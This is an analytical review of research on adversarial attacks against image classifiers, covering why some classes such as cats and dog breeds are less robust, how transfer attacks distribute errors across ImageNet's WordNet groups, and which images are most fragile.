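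Tian and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. Their attack made a model classify 200 cat images as dogs. When they retrained the model without dogs, the attack failed on 119 of these images but still succeeded on the other 81. Removing any class makes the task easier, so the attack might have failed on some of the 119 whichever class was removed. Still, Lee and colleagues found that cat becomes the most accurate class when the other classes are vehicles, and the two results together are good evidence that neighbouring classes cause much of the vulnerability.

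Cats may do badly partly because of the backgrounds they are photographed against, such as sofas and carpets, and not only because of what cats look like. Tian and colleagues noticed that the most robust cat photographs had plain white backgrounds, so they replaced the background of all 1,000 cat test images with white. The model's accuracy on cats under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while its accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. In a second experiment, they gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, and the adversarially trained model confused digits that shared a colour when it was attacked.

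Non-robust features may also explain the uneven robustness, since an attack would do more harm to a class that depended on them more. To test this, Benz and colleagues built one training set that contained mainly non-robust features and another that contained mainly robust ones, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. Accuracy differed between classes in both cases, so non-robust features are not necessary for uneven accuracy. However, the test measured only clean accuracy, so it doesn't show how much these features add to the differences between classes under attack.

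### Does the ranking survive transfer?

Nearly all of these results come from white-box attacks, but one of the five attacks Tian and colleagues used was a transfer attack. They ran PGD on an ordinary Wide ResNet and tested the four adversarially trained models on the resulting images. The table gives those models' accuracy on cats and cars. Mądry training is the basic form of adversarial training, and MART and HE are two later variants.

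| Training of the victim | Cat, white-box PGD | Car, white-box PGD | Cat, transferred PGD | Car, transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 25.3% | 71.6% | 68.3% | 87.7% |
| TRADES | 29.4% | 80.6% | 68.0% | 92.3% |
| MART | 35.4% | 78.0% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| HE | 34.5% | 79.3% | 60.8% | 95.9% |

Cat remains the least robust class and car the most robust, though the gap between them narrows from 43–51 points to 19–35. The order of the other classes also changes little. For each of the four models, the rank correlation between the two attacks is between 0.88 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

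The ranking of classes under transfer may mostly reflect their ranking on clean images, so it doesn't show that cats are especially vulnerable to transfer. The TRADES model recognised only 71.0% of the cat images before the transferred attack and 68.0% after it. The number of correctly classified cats fell from 710 to 680, a net success rate of about 4% for the attack. If the same model recognised 96.3% of clean car images, which is plausible, the success rate for cars would also be about 4%. A stronger transfer attack, perhaps from a surrogate that had itself undergone adversarial training, could show whether the two rankings differ.

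Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, also report that birds and cats are easier to attack than frogs and trucks. They used two attacks that need no gradients. One changes a few pixels by any amount (an L0 limit), and the other changes every pixel slightly (an L∞ limit). In both, an evolutionary algorithm proposes changes, checks the model's confidence in the true class, and builds on the changes that lower it most. The algorithm queries the attacked model directly, so these results do not measure transfer. The study used 100 images, or about ten per class, so the measured success rate for a class with a true rate of 50% would vary by about 16 points through chance alone. Kotyan and Vargas also tested their adversarial examples on other networks, but they reported those results by pair of networks, not by class, so the study cannot show whether the ranking holds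 under transfer.

### A score that needs no attack

The same classes come out weakest when researchers don't attack the models at all. *GF-Score* computes robustness from the confidence of a model in its answers. For an image x of class y, the score is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\left\{\,p_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x),\ 0\,\right\}$$

where p_j(x) is the model's confidence in class j, between 0 and 1. If the model gives the true class 0.7 and the best wrong class 0.2, the score is 1.253 × 0.5, or about 0.63. A misclassified image scores zero. The score of a class is the average over its images, some of which come from a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling the data. Evaluating a model takes one pass over the images and no search for perturbations.

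*GF-Score* describes g(x) as certified, meaning that no change with a Euclidean length below g(x) can alter the prediction. This is doubtful for individual images. The confidences depend on a temperature, a number that divides the model's raw class scores. Changing the temperature changes none of the model's predictions, so it can't change how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example. Yet calibrating the temperature raised the overall score of the strongest ImageNet model from 0.545 to 0.800. With the method used for ImageNet, a low enough temperature would give every correctly classified image a score close to 1.253, however fragile the image. The scores make more sense as a comparison of confidence between classes than as a guarantee.

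Among 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, cat was the worst class in 13 and dog in the other four. Car was the best in ten. This consistency is impressive, but several of the models come from the same research groups, and all used the same data. The paper's cautious error bound allows each class score to be off by 0.069. Cat never trailed the next-lowest class by more than 0.118, which is less than the two scores' combined possible error, so the scores don't establish which of the two is weaker in any single model. The gap between cat and car is well beyond the bound in most of the stronger models.

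On ImageNet, *GF-Score* lists viaduct as the worst class in three of five models, with a score of 0.000 in two of those three. However, the identifier printed beside the name, n04525038, belongs to velvet in ImageNet's list of classes, so the weak class is probably velvet.

*GF-Score* also finds that the gap between the best and the worst class tends to grow as models become more robust, but in proportion to the average it tends to shrink. The model with the highest accuracy under attack had a gap of 0.333, and the one with the lowest had a gap of 0.127. The Gini coefficient, which divides the typical difference between classes by their average, was 0.135 for the first and 0.218 for the second. The clean errors of cat and car also showed that a gap can widen in points without widening in proportion. Whether robust models are less fair therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

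### Training methods that narrow the gap

One remedy is to give the weak classes more weight in training. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the others by the same amount. This narrowed the gap between the worst class and the average under attack from more than 30 points to about 15. Cat gained around 7 points, but average accuracy under attack fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the narrowing came from the other classes getting worse.

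Xu and colleagues found out why weights alone do so little. They split the robust error into the standard error and a boundary error, the share of images that the model gets right until someone attacks them. When they gave more weight to the boundary error of deer, it fell, but the standard error of deer rose. Their method, Fair Robust Learning, therefore also trains the weak classes against larger perturbations, up to 16/255. On CIFAR-10 it gave these accuracies under attack:

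| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, with a strong penalty | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Fair Robust Learning, weights only | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Fair Robust Learning, larger perturbations only | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Fair Robust Learning, both | 47.3% | 30.5% |

The full method beats plain adversarial training on both measures but loses 1.5 points of average accuracy on clean images. Compared with TRADES, it scores 8.1 points higher on the worst class and 3.4 points lower on average.

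If similar classes cause the problem, a more precise remedy is to put less emphasis on robustness for the classes most similar to the weak one. Tian and colleagues reduced the robustness penalty in TRADES for dogs alone. Accuracy on attacked cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, but accuracy on attacked dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%. Lee and colleagues set the weights and training perturbations of all classes according to how similar the classes are, so that improving hard classes mainly lowers robustness in similar classes and has little effect on vehicles. They report better results for the worst class with no loss of average robustness.

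Other methods let the training choose the weights. With R_k for the average loss of class k under attack, they solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w \in W}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k(\theta)$$

If W contains every set of weights that add up to 1, all the weight goes to the worst class, as in WAT. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, start from a ResNet-18 with 71.9% accuracy on attacked ships and 21.2% on attacked cats. They restrict W to weights within a fixed distance of equal weights. As long as no weight reaches zero, the inner maximum then equals the average class loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the class losses. Earlier methods alternate between adjusting the class weights and adjusting the network, but this formula makes that unnecessary.

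*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) penalises the spectral norm of the table of confusions between classes. This norm measures how strongly errors concentrate in particular directions. The paper reports higher average and worst-class accuracy than Fair Robust Learning. Two passes of extra training noticeably improved the worst class of an existing model, with little or no loss in average accuracy. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) trains a small network to imitate the probabilities of a larger one, and makes those probabilities more decisive for the hard classes. It judges the result by the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their average, so lowering every class's accuracy in the same proportion does not improve the score.

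The newest gains are modest. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, special treatment of hard training images raised a TRADES model's average accuracy under a strong attack from 54.08% to 54.45%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.66% to 83.82%. The paper reports that its method helps both the five easier classes and the five harder ones. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines networks trained for different goals, achieves its largest gains on bird, cat, deer and dog, but those four were still the weak classes in every model it compared.

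## Dogs and birds in ImageNet: transfer rates by animal group

ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dogs, nearly all of them breeds, while CIFAR-10 has only one. The usual success rate counts a beagle mistaken for a basset hound the same as a beagle mistaken for a bus. Ozbulak and colleagues separated these errors for transferred attacks using WordNet, the database of English words from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges words in a hierarchy, in which a beagle is a kind of dog, a dog is a kind of canine, and a canine is a kind of mammal.

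### Seven networks and two attacks

Five of the seven networks are convolutional (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two are vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Large). Each network served in turn as the surrogate, with the other six as victims, making 42 surrogate-victim pairs. The 19,025 images that all seven classified correctly come from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000. The adversarial examples came from the team's earlier study of how much the choice of images affects an attack.

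One attack was PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 38/255. The other was the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change Δ that works:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 + f(x+\Delta), \qquad f(x) = \max\left(\max_{i \neq c} g_i(x) - g_c(x),\ -\kappa\right)$$

Here g_i(x) is the surrogate's raw score for class i, and c is the wrong class the attacker chose. f falls as the score for c rises relative to the other classes, and stops falling once c leads by κ, which was 20 in this study. A larger lead on the surrogate gives the image a better chance of fooling another model. Both attacks aimed at a chosen class, but any wrong answer from the victim counted as a transfer.

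With 42 network pairs and two attacks, each image had 84 chances to transfer, which makes 1.6 million attempts across all images. The study's 289,244 "adversarial examples" are the attempts that succeeded, so an image that fooled three victims counts three times. The overall success rate was 18.1%, ranging from 1.4% for CW examples made on SqueezeNet and tested on ViT-Large to 68.4% for CW examples made on AlexNet and tested on SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet was the victim in 29% of the successes and ViT-Large in 6%, so the totals mostly reflect the weaker networks.

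Ozbulak and colleagues chose a budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255, to obtain many transfers. Changes that large are often visible. Still, PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 only 31.5% of the time, less than the 36.5% that Wang and colleagues report for I-FGSM with the smaller budget. One likely reason is that an attack aimed at a particular class transfers less well than one meant to cause any error.

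### Where the transferred images landed

In 71.1% of the transfers, the victim's wrong answer was already among its top five classes for the clean image. (The paper's text also gives a count, 215,717, which would be 74.6%.) The first of the five is the correct class, so these answers fell in only four of the 999 wrong classes for each image. An even spread would have put 0.4% of answers in those four. The second and third classes alone accounted for 59.6%.

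This is surprising for a targeted attack. The surrogate classified the image as the attacker's chosen class, yet the victim usually predicted a class that it had already ranked as likely before the attack. The perturbation seems to have weakened the evidence for the true class on both models but created strong evidence for the chosen class only on the surrogate. Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these errors "plausible misclassifications" and doubt that they should count as adversarial successes.

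The study did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. Noise of up to 38/255 might also make AlexNet confuse similar classes, so it is hard to tell how many of the errors required an attack. The procedure may also favour similar classes, because the researchers checked the models at every iteration and stopped when an image became adversarial. The recorded answer may therefore often be the first wrong class the image reached. A real attacker who submits only the finished image could not make these checks.

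The share in the top five also depends on the victim model. For images of organisms, it was 86.8% on AlexNet, 55.6% on ViT-Base and 62.0% on ViT-Large. For birds, it was only 41.1% on ViT-Base.

When victim models misclassified canines and birds, they usually chose another class from the same group in the hierarchy. Of the 53,294 transfers from canine images, 84.6% ended in another canine class. The canine group has 130 classes, mostly dog breeds but also wolves and foxes, so an even spread over all wrong answers would have kept 12.9% of the errors in the group. For birds, 71.4% of the errors stayed in the group, compared with 5.8% under an even spread. Errors on bird images therefore stayed in the group less often than errors on canine images, but more often relative to the group's size.

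### Transfers per image

Ozbulak and colleagues report the number of transfers from each group, which depends on how many images the group has. They don't report rates per image, but their counts are enough to calculate them:

$$\text{canines: } \frac{53{,}294}{2{,}502} = 21.3 \qquad\qquad \text{birds: } \frac{22{,}402}{1{,}937} = 11.6$$

Out of 84 chances, these are success rates of 25.4% and 13.8%. By the usual measure, dogs are almost twice as vulnerable as birds. Subtracting the errors that stayed within the group gives a different picture:

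$$\text{canines: } \frac{53{,}294 - 45{,}089}{2{,}502} = 3.3 \qquad\qquad \text{birds: } \frac{22{,}402 - 15{,}993}{1{,}937} = 3.3$$

Attacks thus make a victim model classify canines as non-canines about as often as they make it classify birds as non-birds. The whole difference in transfer rate between the two groups comes from confusion within each group, which for canines is mostly between breeds.

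The table gives the same calculation for other groups. The two columns of transfers per image are calculated from the paper's counts, and the other columns come directly from the paper.

| Group | Classes | Images | Transfers per image | Share staying in the group | Transfers per image that leave the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 2,502 | 21.3 | 84.6% | 3.3 |
| Birds | 59 | 1,937 | 11.6 | 71.4% | 3.3 |
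| Reptiles | 36 | 547 | 14.0 | 62.8% | 5.2 |
| Insects | 27 | 652 | 12.0 | 56.9% | 5.2 |
| Primates | 20 | 475 | 19.6 | 56.8% | 8.5 |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 419 | 14.8 | 44.3% | 8.2 |
| Aquatic vertebrates | 16 | 366 | 14.6 | 44.5% | 8.1 |
| Felines | 13 | 319 | 12.2 | 51.3% | 5.9 |
| Devices | 125 | 1,901 | 12.9 | 33.7% | 8.5 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 879 | 10.6 | 58.6% | 4.4 |
| Garments | 24 | 295 | 21.1 | 23.4% | 16.1 |
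| Geological formations | 10 | 139 | 26.1 | 39.6% | 15.8 |

The gap between canines and birds, 9.7 transfers per image, is too large to be explained by chance. The 84 attempts on one image are not independent, because an image that fools one victim model tends to fool others. But even if each image transferred on all 84 attempts or on none, the standard error would be only about 0.7 transfers per image in each group.

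The selection of images is a greater concern. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and selection left about 33 per class for birds and about 19 for canines. The remaining dog photographs are those that even AlexNet and SqueezeNet could assign to the right breed, so a typical dog photograph is probably easier to push into another breed than the 21.3 figure suggests.

### How much depends on the size of the group

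A misclassified canine image can be assigned to any of 129 other canine classes, compared with 58 other bird classes for a bird image and 19 other primate classes for a primate image. More of a large group's errors will therefore stay within the group, even if its images are no more alike than those in a small group. This makes large groups look safer in the last column of the table.

Four of WordNet's vertebrate groups show how strong this effect could be. The number of transfers per image that leave the group is 2.7 for mammals (218 classes), 3.3 for birds (59), 5.2 for reptiles (36) and 8.1 for aquatic vertebrates (16), so it rises as the number of classes falls. The higher rate for primates than for canines (8.5 against 3.3) is therefore weak evidence that attacks disguise monkeys better than dogs. A monkey mistaken for a dog counts as leaving the primates, even though both are mammals,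 while a dog mistaken for a wolf is still counted as a canine.

Some comparisons hold despite this objection. Felines have fewer classes than primates, which should make more of their errors leave the group, yet they have fewer errors outside the group per image (5.9 against 8.5) and fewer transfers overall. They also have fewer transfers per image than the average of 15.2 for all of ImageNet, although cat is usually the weakest class in CIFAR-10. These two results are compatible because ImageNet's felines include lions and cheetahs, its photographs are much larger, and the filter removed every image that was difficult for any of the networks.

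Group size also doesn't explain the difference between animals and artefacts. Devices have 125 classes, almost as many as canines, but only 33.7% of their errors stayed within the group. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that errors stay within a group more often for organisms than for artefacts. This is true of the smaller groups but not of the two main branches, where 90.0% and 89.3% of errors stayed within the branch.

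This is probably because WordNet groups artefacts by what they are for, while animals that share an ancestor usually look alike. Only 1.6% of errors on the 12 classes of mechanisms stayed within that group, compared with 58.6% for wheeled vehicles, which do resemble each other.

Garments match canines at 21.1 transfers per image, but 16.1 of these are to classes outside the garment group. Excluding errors within a group would therefore rank garments far above dogs, although their ordinary success rates are the same. Many of the 16.1 may be confusions between similar things, since a photograph of a garment often shows other clothing too. In the broader clothing group, which has 49 classes, 38.8% of errors stayed within the group. Geological formations and beverages have more transfers per image than dogs, at 26.1 and 30.7, but there are only 40 beverage images, too few for a reliable ranking.

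### Results for each attack and each victim

The large PGD budget might have produced the pattern, so the supplement's separate results for CW are a useful check. They agree closely on the share of canine errors that stay in the group, which is 85.7% with PGD and 83.2% with CW. Per image, with 42 chances for each attack, the transfers were:

| Attack | Canines, all | Birds, all | Canines, leaving the group | Birds, leaving the group |
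|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.0 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| CW | 9.3 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Canines transferred nearly twice as often as birds under both attacks. Outside their own group, birds did slightly worse under PGD and canines slightly worse under CW. The exact tie at 3.3 is therefore partly a coincidence that comes from combining the two attacks, but the difference is small under each one.

The results are similar for each victim network. Canine images fooled all seven networks more often than bird images did, from 1.6 times as often on SqueezeNet to 2.9 times on ViT-Large. For misclassifications outside the animal's own group, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.4, with a higher rate for birds on four networks and for canines on three. So the pattern doesn't come from the two weakest networks alone. If anything, the extra vulnerability of canine images is larger on the transformers, which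 are harder to fool overall.

### Does a wrong breed count as a successful attack?

Confusions of one canine class with another make up 15.6% of all transfers in the study. Without them, the overall success rate across ImageNet would fall from 18.1% to 15.3%.

One argument against counting confusions between similar classes is that they often do no harm. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car. It hardly matters if the car mistakes a Persian cat for a Siamese cat, but mistaking the cat for a minimum-speed sign could cause an accident. *The Importance of Image Interpretation* (Zhao, Dang and Larson, 2022) adds that a commercial service has its own list of labels, which the attacker doesn't know. If the service returns "dog" for a basenji, a breed of dog, the label differs from ImageNet's but is correct.

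The opposite argument is that if a classifier's job is to distinguish breeds, a wrong breed is a complete failure. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu want a measure of severity, but they concede in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) that a robust system should resist every change of label. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), a study of attacks that add misleading text to images, counts all misclassifications because confusing one road sign with another could be dangerous. A rule that ignores errors within a group would not count a stop sign misclassified as a speed-limit sign, because both are road signs.

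The harm therefore depends on the application, and a fixed hierarchy can't measure it. When comparing classes, it makes sense to report both the ordinary rate and the rate for errors outside the group. Together they show that the model often gets the breed wrong in adversarial dog images but rarely classifies them as anything other than canines.

A further question is whether attacks stay within a group because they can't leave it or because nothing in their objective asks them to. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a hierarchical adversarial example as one whose wrong label belongs to a different coarse class. Kumano and colleagues looked for fast ways to make such examples. An ordinary attack on a Persian cat succeeds as soon as "Siamese cat" gets the higher score. One of their alternatives replaces the usual loss with

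$$L = -\ln \sum_{i \in S(y)} p_i(x)$$

where S(y) is the set of all classes in the same group as the true class y. Moving probability from Persian to Siamese leaves this sum unchanged, so the attack makes progress only by lowering the probability of the whole group.

On an ordinary CIFAR-100 model, standard PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the share of images assigned to the right group from 87.5% to 26.5%. The best attacks designed to push images out of their group reduced it to zero. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 81.7%, 12.2% and zero. Standard attacks therefore usually caused errors between groups in Kumano and colleagues' own experiments, although their paper says such attacks cannot. However, their ImageNet groups averaged only 1.8 classes, so leaving one was easy.

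These were white-box attacks, and the results may not carry over to transfer. In the seven-network study, the attacker chose a class and got the surrogate to predict it, yet the victim mostly classified the canine images as other canines. Moving an image out of its group is easy on a known model but much harder on a different one.

Transferred attacks can still make a service return only unrelated labels often enough to matter. Zhao, Dang and Larson attacked 400 images on four surrogates at once, with a budget of 16/255, and submitted them to Google Cloud Vision. A human judge counted an untargeted success only if none of the labels returned, up to ten per image, was related to the true class. The label-detection service returned no related label for 9.75% of the clean images and 35.0% of those from the strongest attack. That is a rise of about 25 points even though near misses did not count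 as successes, but it rests on one judge's opinion. For the object-detection service, the rate rose from 31.5% to 62.5%.

### Scores based on semantic distance

Researchers can grade errors by the distance between the true and predicted classes, rather than by whether both fall in the same group. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) measures this distance using the two classes' lowest common ancestor in a hierarchy such as WordNet. Two dog breeds meet at "dog", while a dog and a bus meet only near the top, so confusing a dog with a bus gets a much larger distance. The paper uses this score to predict how well models perform on unfamiliar data, not to evaluate attacks. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* applies the same idea to attacks on iNaturalist-H, a large dataset with a hierarchy of labels.

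Mopuri and colleagues used a similar WordNet measure, which has a maximum of 1 for identical classes, and counted an attack as successful only if the old and new labels had a similarity below 0.7. They tested seven white-box attacks on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary between classes, almost always swapped the model's first and second choices and changed the label's meaning the least. Universal perturbations changed it much more, a difference that an ordinary success rate would not show.

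Two classes can be far apart in WordNet even when their pictures look alike. Mopuri and colleagues found that their models readily confused mixing bowls with eggnog, a drink that people usually photograph in a bowl. WordNet puts a kitchen utensil and a drink far apart, so this understandable mistake would be scored as severe. The researchers therefore also measured similarity by the angle between the class vectors in the model's last layer.

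*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* computes a graded score from the last layer. It ranks all classes by their similarity to the true class and scales the predicted class's rank to between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.13 when CLIP, a model trained on images and text, chose the most similar class as the target, and 0.31 when it chose the least similar. PGD reached even the least similar targets on at least 99% of the images. But the researchers ran every attack directly on the model they were testing, so the result is only weak evidence of how far a transferred image can move a prediction from the true class.

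Recent work on transfer is only beginning to account for these distances. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates adversarial images from written descriptions and uses a label hierarchy to decide whether the victim's answer differs in meaning from the description. Because it creates new images instead of slightly changing existing ones, its results don't show whether a particular photograph of a dog would still be classified as a dog after an attack. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues adds newer transformers such as Swin and PiT as victims but still counts every wrong label equally.

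## Fragile images: whether the class or the image is vulnerable

A 30% transfer rate for a class could mean that every image is slightly vulnerable, or that attacks on a few images transfer almost every time while the rest are safe. The rates for dogs and birds don't show which is true because they are averages over thousands of photographs. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), the earlier study those rates come from, scored each of the 19,025 photographs individually.

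### Scores from 0 to 42

An image's score for a given attack is the number of surrogate-victim pairs, out of 42, in which its adversarial example fools the victim. Besides PGD and CW, the study used MI-FGSM, a form of I-FGSM with momentum, in which each step also follows the direction of the earlier steps. The mean score, calculated from the paper's totals, is 9.1 for PGD, 6.1 for CW and 28.2 for MI-FGSM.

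Across the three attacks, 585 images (3%) averaged under 5 and 1,743 (9%) averaged over 25. An image that transferred in all 42 pairs under MI-FGSM and in none under the other two would average only 14, so the images above 25 must also transfer often under PGD or CW.

Luck cannot explain so many high scores. Each attack used a randomly drawn target class and was tested on six victims, so one lucky draw could add six successes to an image's score. But even if all six victims always gave the same result, fewer than 100 of 19,025 equally vulnerable images would average more than 25. High-scoring images also tended to need smaller perturbations, although the correlation was mild.

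The predicted label of many images changed without any attack. Within the same limit of 38/255, the researchers tried two kinds of random noise and a brightness shift (adding the same number to every pixel value), which they call a change in contrast. For 9,615 images, about half, at least one network then predicted the wrong class. An image could easily count as misclassified, because they tried up to eleven patterns of Gaussian noise and every brightness shift from −38 to 38, and a single error by the weakest network was enough.

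Still, PGD examples made from these 9,615 "fragile" images transferred far more often than those made from the other 9,410. Some of the transfers counted in the dog and bird rates must therefore have come from images that could be misclassified after ordinary noise was added. The attack may still have been necessary in those cases, because the noise may have fooled a different network than the PGD example did.

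### How close the second choice is

Scoring an image on 42 pairs takes a lot of computing. Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a cheaper predictor and found one in the probabilities that a network gives the clean image. They divided the second-highest probability by the highest:

$$Q(x) = \frac{p_{(2)}(x)}{p_{(1)}(x)} = e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the raw scores of the same two classes. Suppose a network gives one beagle photograph a probability of 0.60 for beagle and 0.30 for basset hound, and another photograph 0.95 and 0.01. The ratios are 0.5 and about 0.01, so the gaps between the raw scores are 0.69 and 4.55, and an attack on the first photograph has a much smaller gap to close.

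The correlation between this ratio and the transfer score was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. For PGD, the ratio therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in scores. Including the second choice seems to add nothing to the prediction of transfer, because one minus the highest probability did at least as well, with correlations of 0.61, 0.57 and 0.43. The ratio was better only at predicting how large a perturbation PGD and CW needed.

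A moderate correlation can still separate the extremes very well. The table gives PGD's success rates for the tenth of images with the lowest ratios, for all images and for the tenth with the highest:

| Surrogate and victim | Lowest ratios | All images | Highest ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet, SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% |
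| ViT-Base, ViT-Large | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |
| ViT-Large, ViT-Base | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |

In the first three rows, the attack almost always fails when the prediction on the clean image is confident. Confidence protects an image much less when the attack transfers between the two transformers. The strength of the attack also matters. MI-FGSM examples made on ViT-Large fooled AlexNet on 80.6% of the images with the lowest ratios and 98.9% of those with the highest. The correlation is probably lower for this attack because nearly every image transfers, which leaves little variation to predict.

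The ratio also leaves out how quickly an attack can close the gap. If a gap of 0.69 shrinks by 0.1 for each unit of change to the image, the attack needs about 7 units. A gap of 4.55 that shrinks by 1 per unit needs fewer than 5, so the image with the more confident prediction is easier to attack. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) accounts for this in attacks that make a pedestrian detector miss people, by dividing the detector's margin by its gradient and correcting for curvature. The result correlated with the effort that several white-box attacks needed, but the correlation may not hold for transfer.

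### Samples of 1,000 images

Most ImageNet studies attack only a sample of the images, often 1,000. To see how much the sample matters, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size and compared the lowest success rate with the highest for the same surrogate and victim. They report differences of up to 12.5 percentage points. (Their supplement contains a slightly larger one, 13.6 points, for PGD examples made on AlexNet and tested on SqueezeNet.)

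The 12.5-point difference is between the two most extreme of 10,000 samples. If half of all images transfer, the success rate in a sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the highest and lowest of 10,000 samples should lie about 12 points apart. Two randomly chosen samples would typically differ by only about 2 points. Random sampling alone would therefore produce roughly the reported difference, so it is not evidence that some images are unusually fragile.

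In the supplement, removing the quarter of images with the highest ratios and the quarter with the lowest reduced the difference for ViT-Large and AlexNet to 7.6 points, but the difference for AlexNet and SqueezeNet was still 10.8 points. For ViT-Large and AlexNet, sampling theory predicts about 10.5 points even after these images are removed, so the benefit of filtering is probably smaller than the reported drop.

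Fragile images are a greater problem when researchers compare classes. In a class of about 19 images, replacing three from the least fragile tenth with three from the most fragile tenth would raise the expected success rate by about 14 points for PGD examples transferred from ViT-Large to AlexNet. The class would look more vulnerable even though its other 16 images were the same.

### Object size and texture

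The probability ratio requires a trained classifier, and it doesn't show what it is about a photograph that makes it fragile. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, propose a measure that they compute from the picture itself. Object texture intensity (OTI) is the total amount of texture on the main object, divided by the size of the image:

$$\mathrm{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{C H W}\,\left\lVert\, \mathrm{object}(x) \odot (f * x) \,\right\rVert_1$$

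C, H and W are the number of colour channels, the height and the width. The Sobel filter f gives large values where neighbouring pixels differ, as they do at edges and in fur. The mask object(x) is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel removes the background, and the norm adds up the absolute values that remain. An object with an average texture value of 30 gives an OTI of 6 if it fills 20% of the image and 18 if it fills 60%. Images with a lower OTI should be more vulnerable.

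Liang and colleagues call the measure model-free because it needs no classifier, although for ImageNet they drew the masks with a neural network that finds the most conspicuous object. They give two reasons why the measure should work. The first is that a small or faint object gives a classifier less evidence, so the image lies closer to the boundary with another class. The second is that adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine detail, and an object with strong detail of its own should withstand them better. The first reason is plausible, but the second does little more than restate the result.

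To test the measure, they ranked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and attacked the 10% with the lowest OTI. The attacks used ResNet-50 or a vision transformer as the surrogate and eight other networks as victims, and their average success rate was 13.39 points higher than for randomly chosen images. The gain was 13.55 points when they used several surrogates at once and 6.79 points for targeted attacks. OTI predicted success better than either the size of the object alone or the texture of the whole image, and object size was generally the better predictor of those two.

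These gains may partly measure how hard the images are to recognise. Liang and colleagues divide the number of misclassified images by the total, and they don't mention removing images that the victim misclassified without the attack, which probably include many with small, faint objects. Results on adversarially trained victims also suggest that recognition difficulty contributes to the gains. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tian and colleagues, attacks from an ordinary surrogate had little effect on such models, yet the gain from choosing low-OTI images was still 12.24 points.

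A second experiment gives better evidence that texture itself matters. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, sharpened photographs slightly before the attack, using a filter that exaggerates the difference between each pixel and its eight neighbours. For one strong attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the average accuracy of 17 victims on the adversarial examples from 41.3% to 56.0%. The photographs kept their classes and their content, so a difference between classes cannot explain the improvement. But the filter also sharpened the background, so the experiment doesn't show that the object's texture in particular matters.

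Liang and colleagues did not test OTI by class. In their examples from two classes, large harps resisted an attack better than small ones, and sturgeon photographed above water resisted better than those in murky underwater photos. These examples suggest that OTI can distinguish more vulnerable images from less vulnerable ones within a class, but they are only illustrations. Ranking all 50,000 images together may also favour entire classes whose objects usually look small or smooth, so part of the 13.39-point gain could come from choosing vulnerable classes.

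### Gradients close to zero

*Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability* (Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues, 2025) defines an image's zero gradient percentage as the percentage of entries in PGD's gradient that are so small they are clipped to zero. Images with a low percentage tend to be more vulnerable.

In a linear model it is easy to see why. An attack that changes every pixel value by ε in the most harmful direction raises a linear loss by

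$$\Delta L = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

where gᵢ is the entry of the gradient for pixel value i. Entries near zero contribute almost nothing, so an image with few of them gives the attacker more pixel values to exploit. The count ignores how large the other entries are, though, and a few very large ones could matter more than many small ones.

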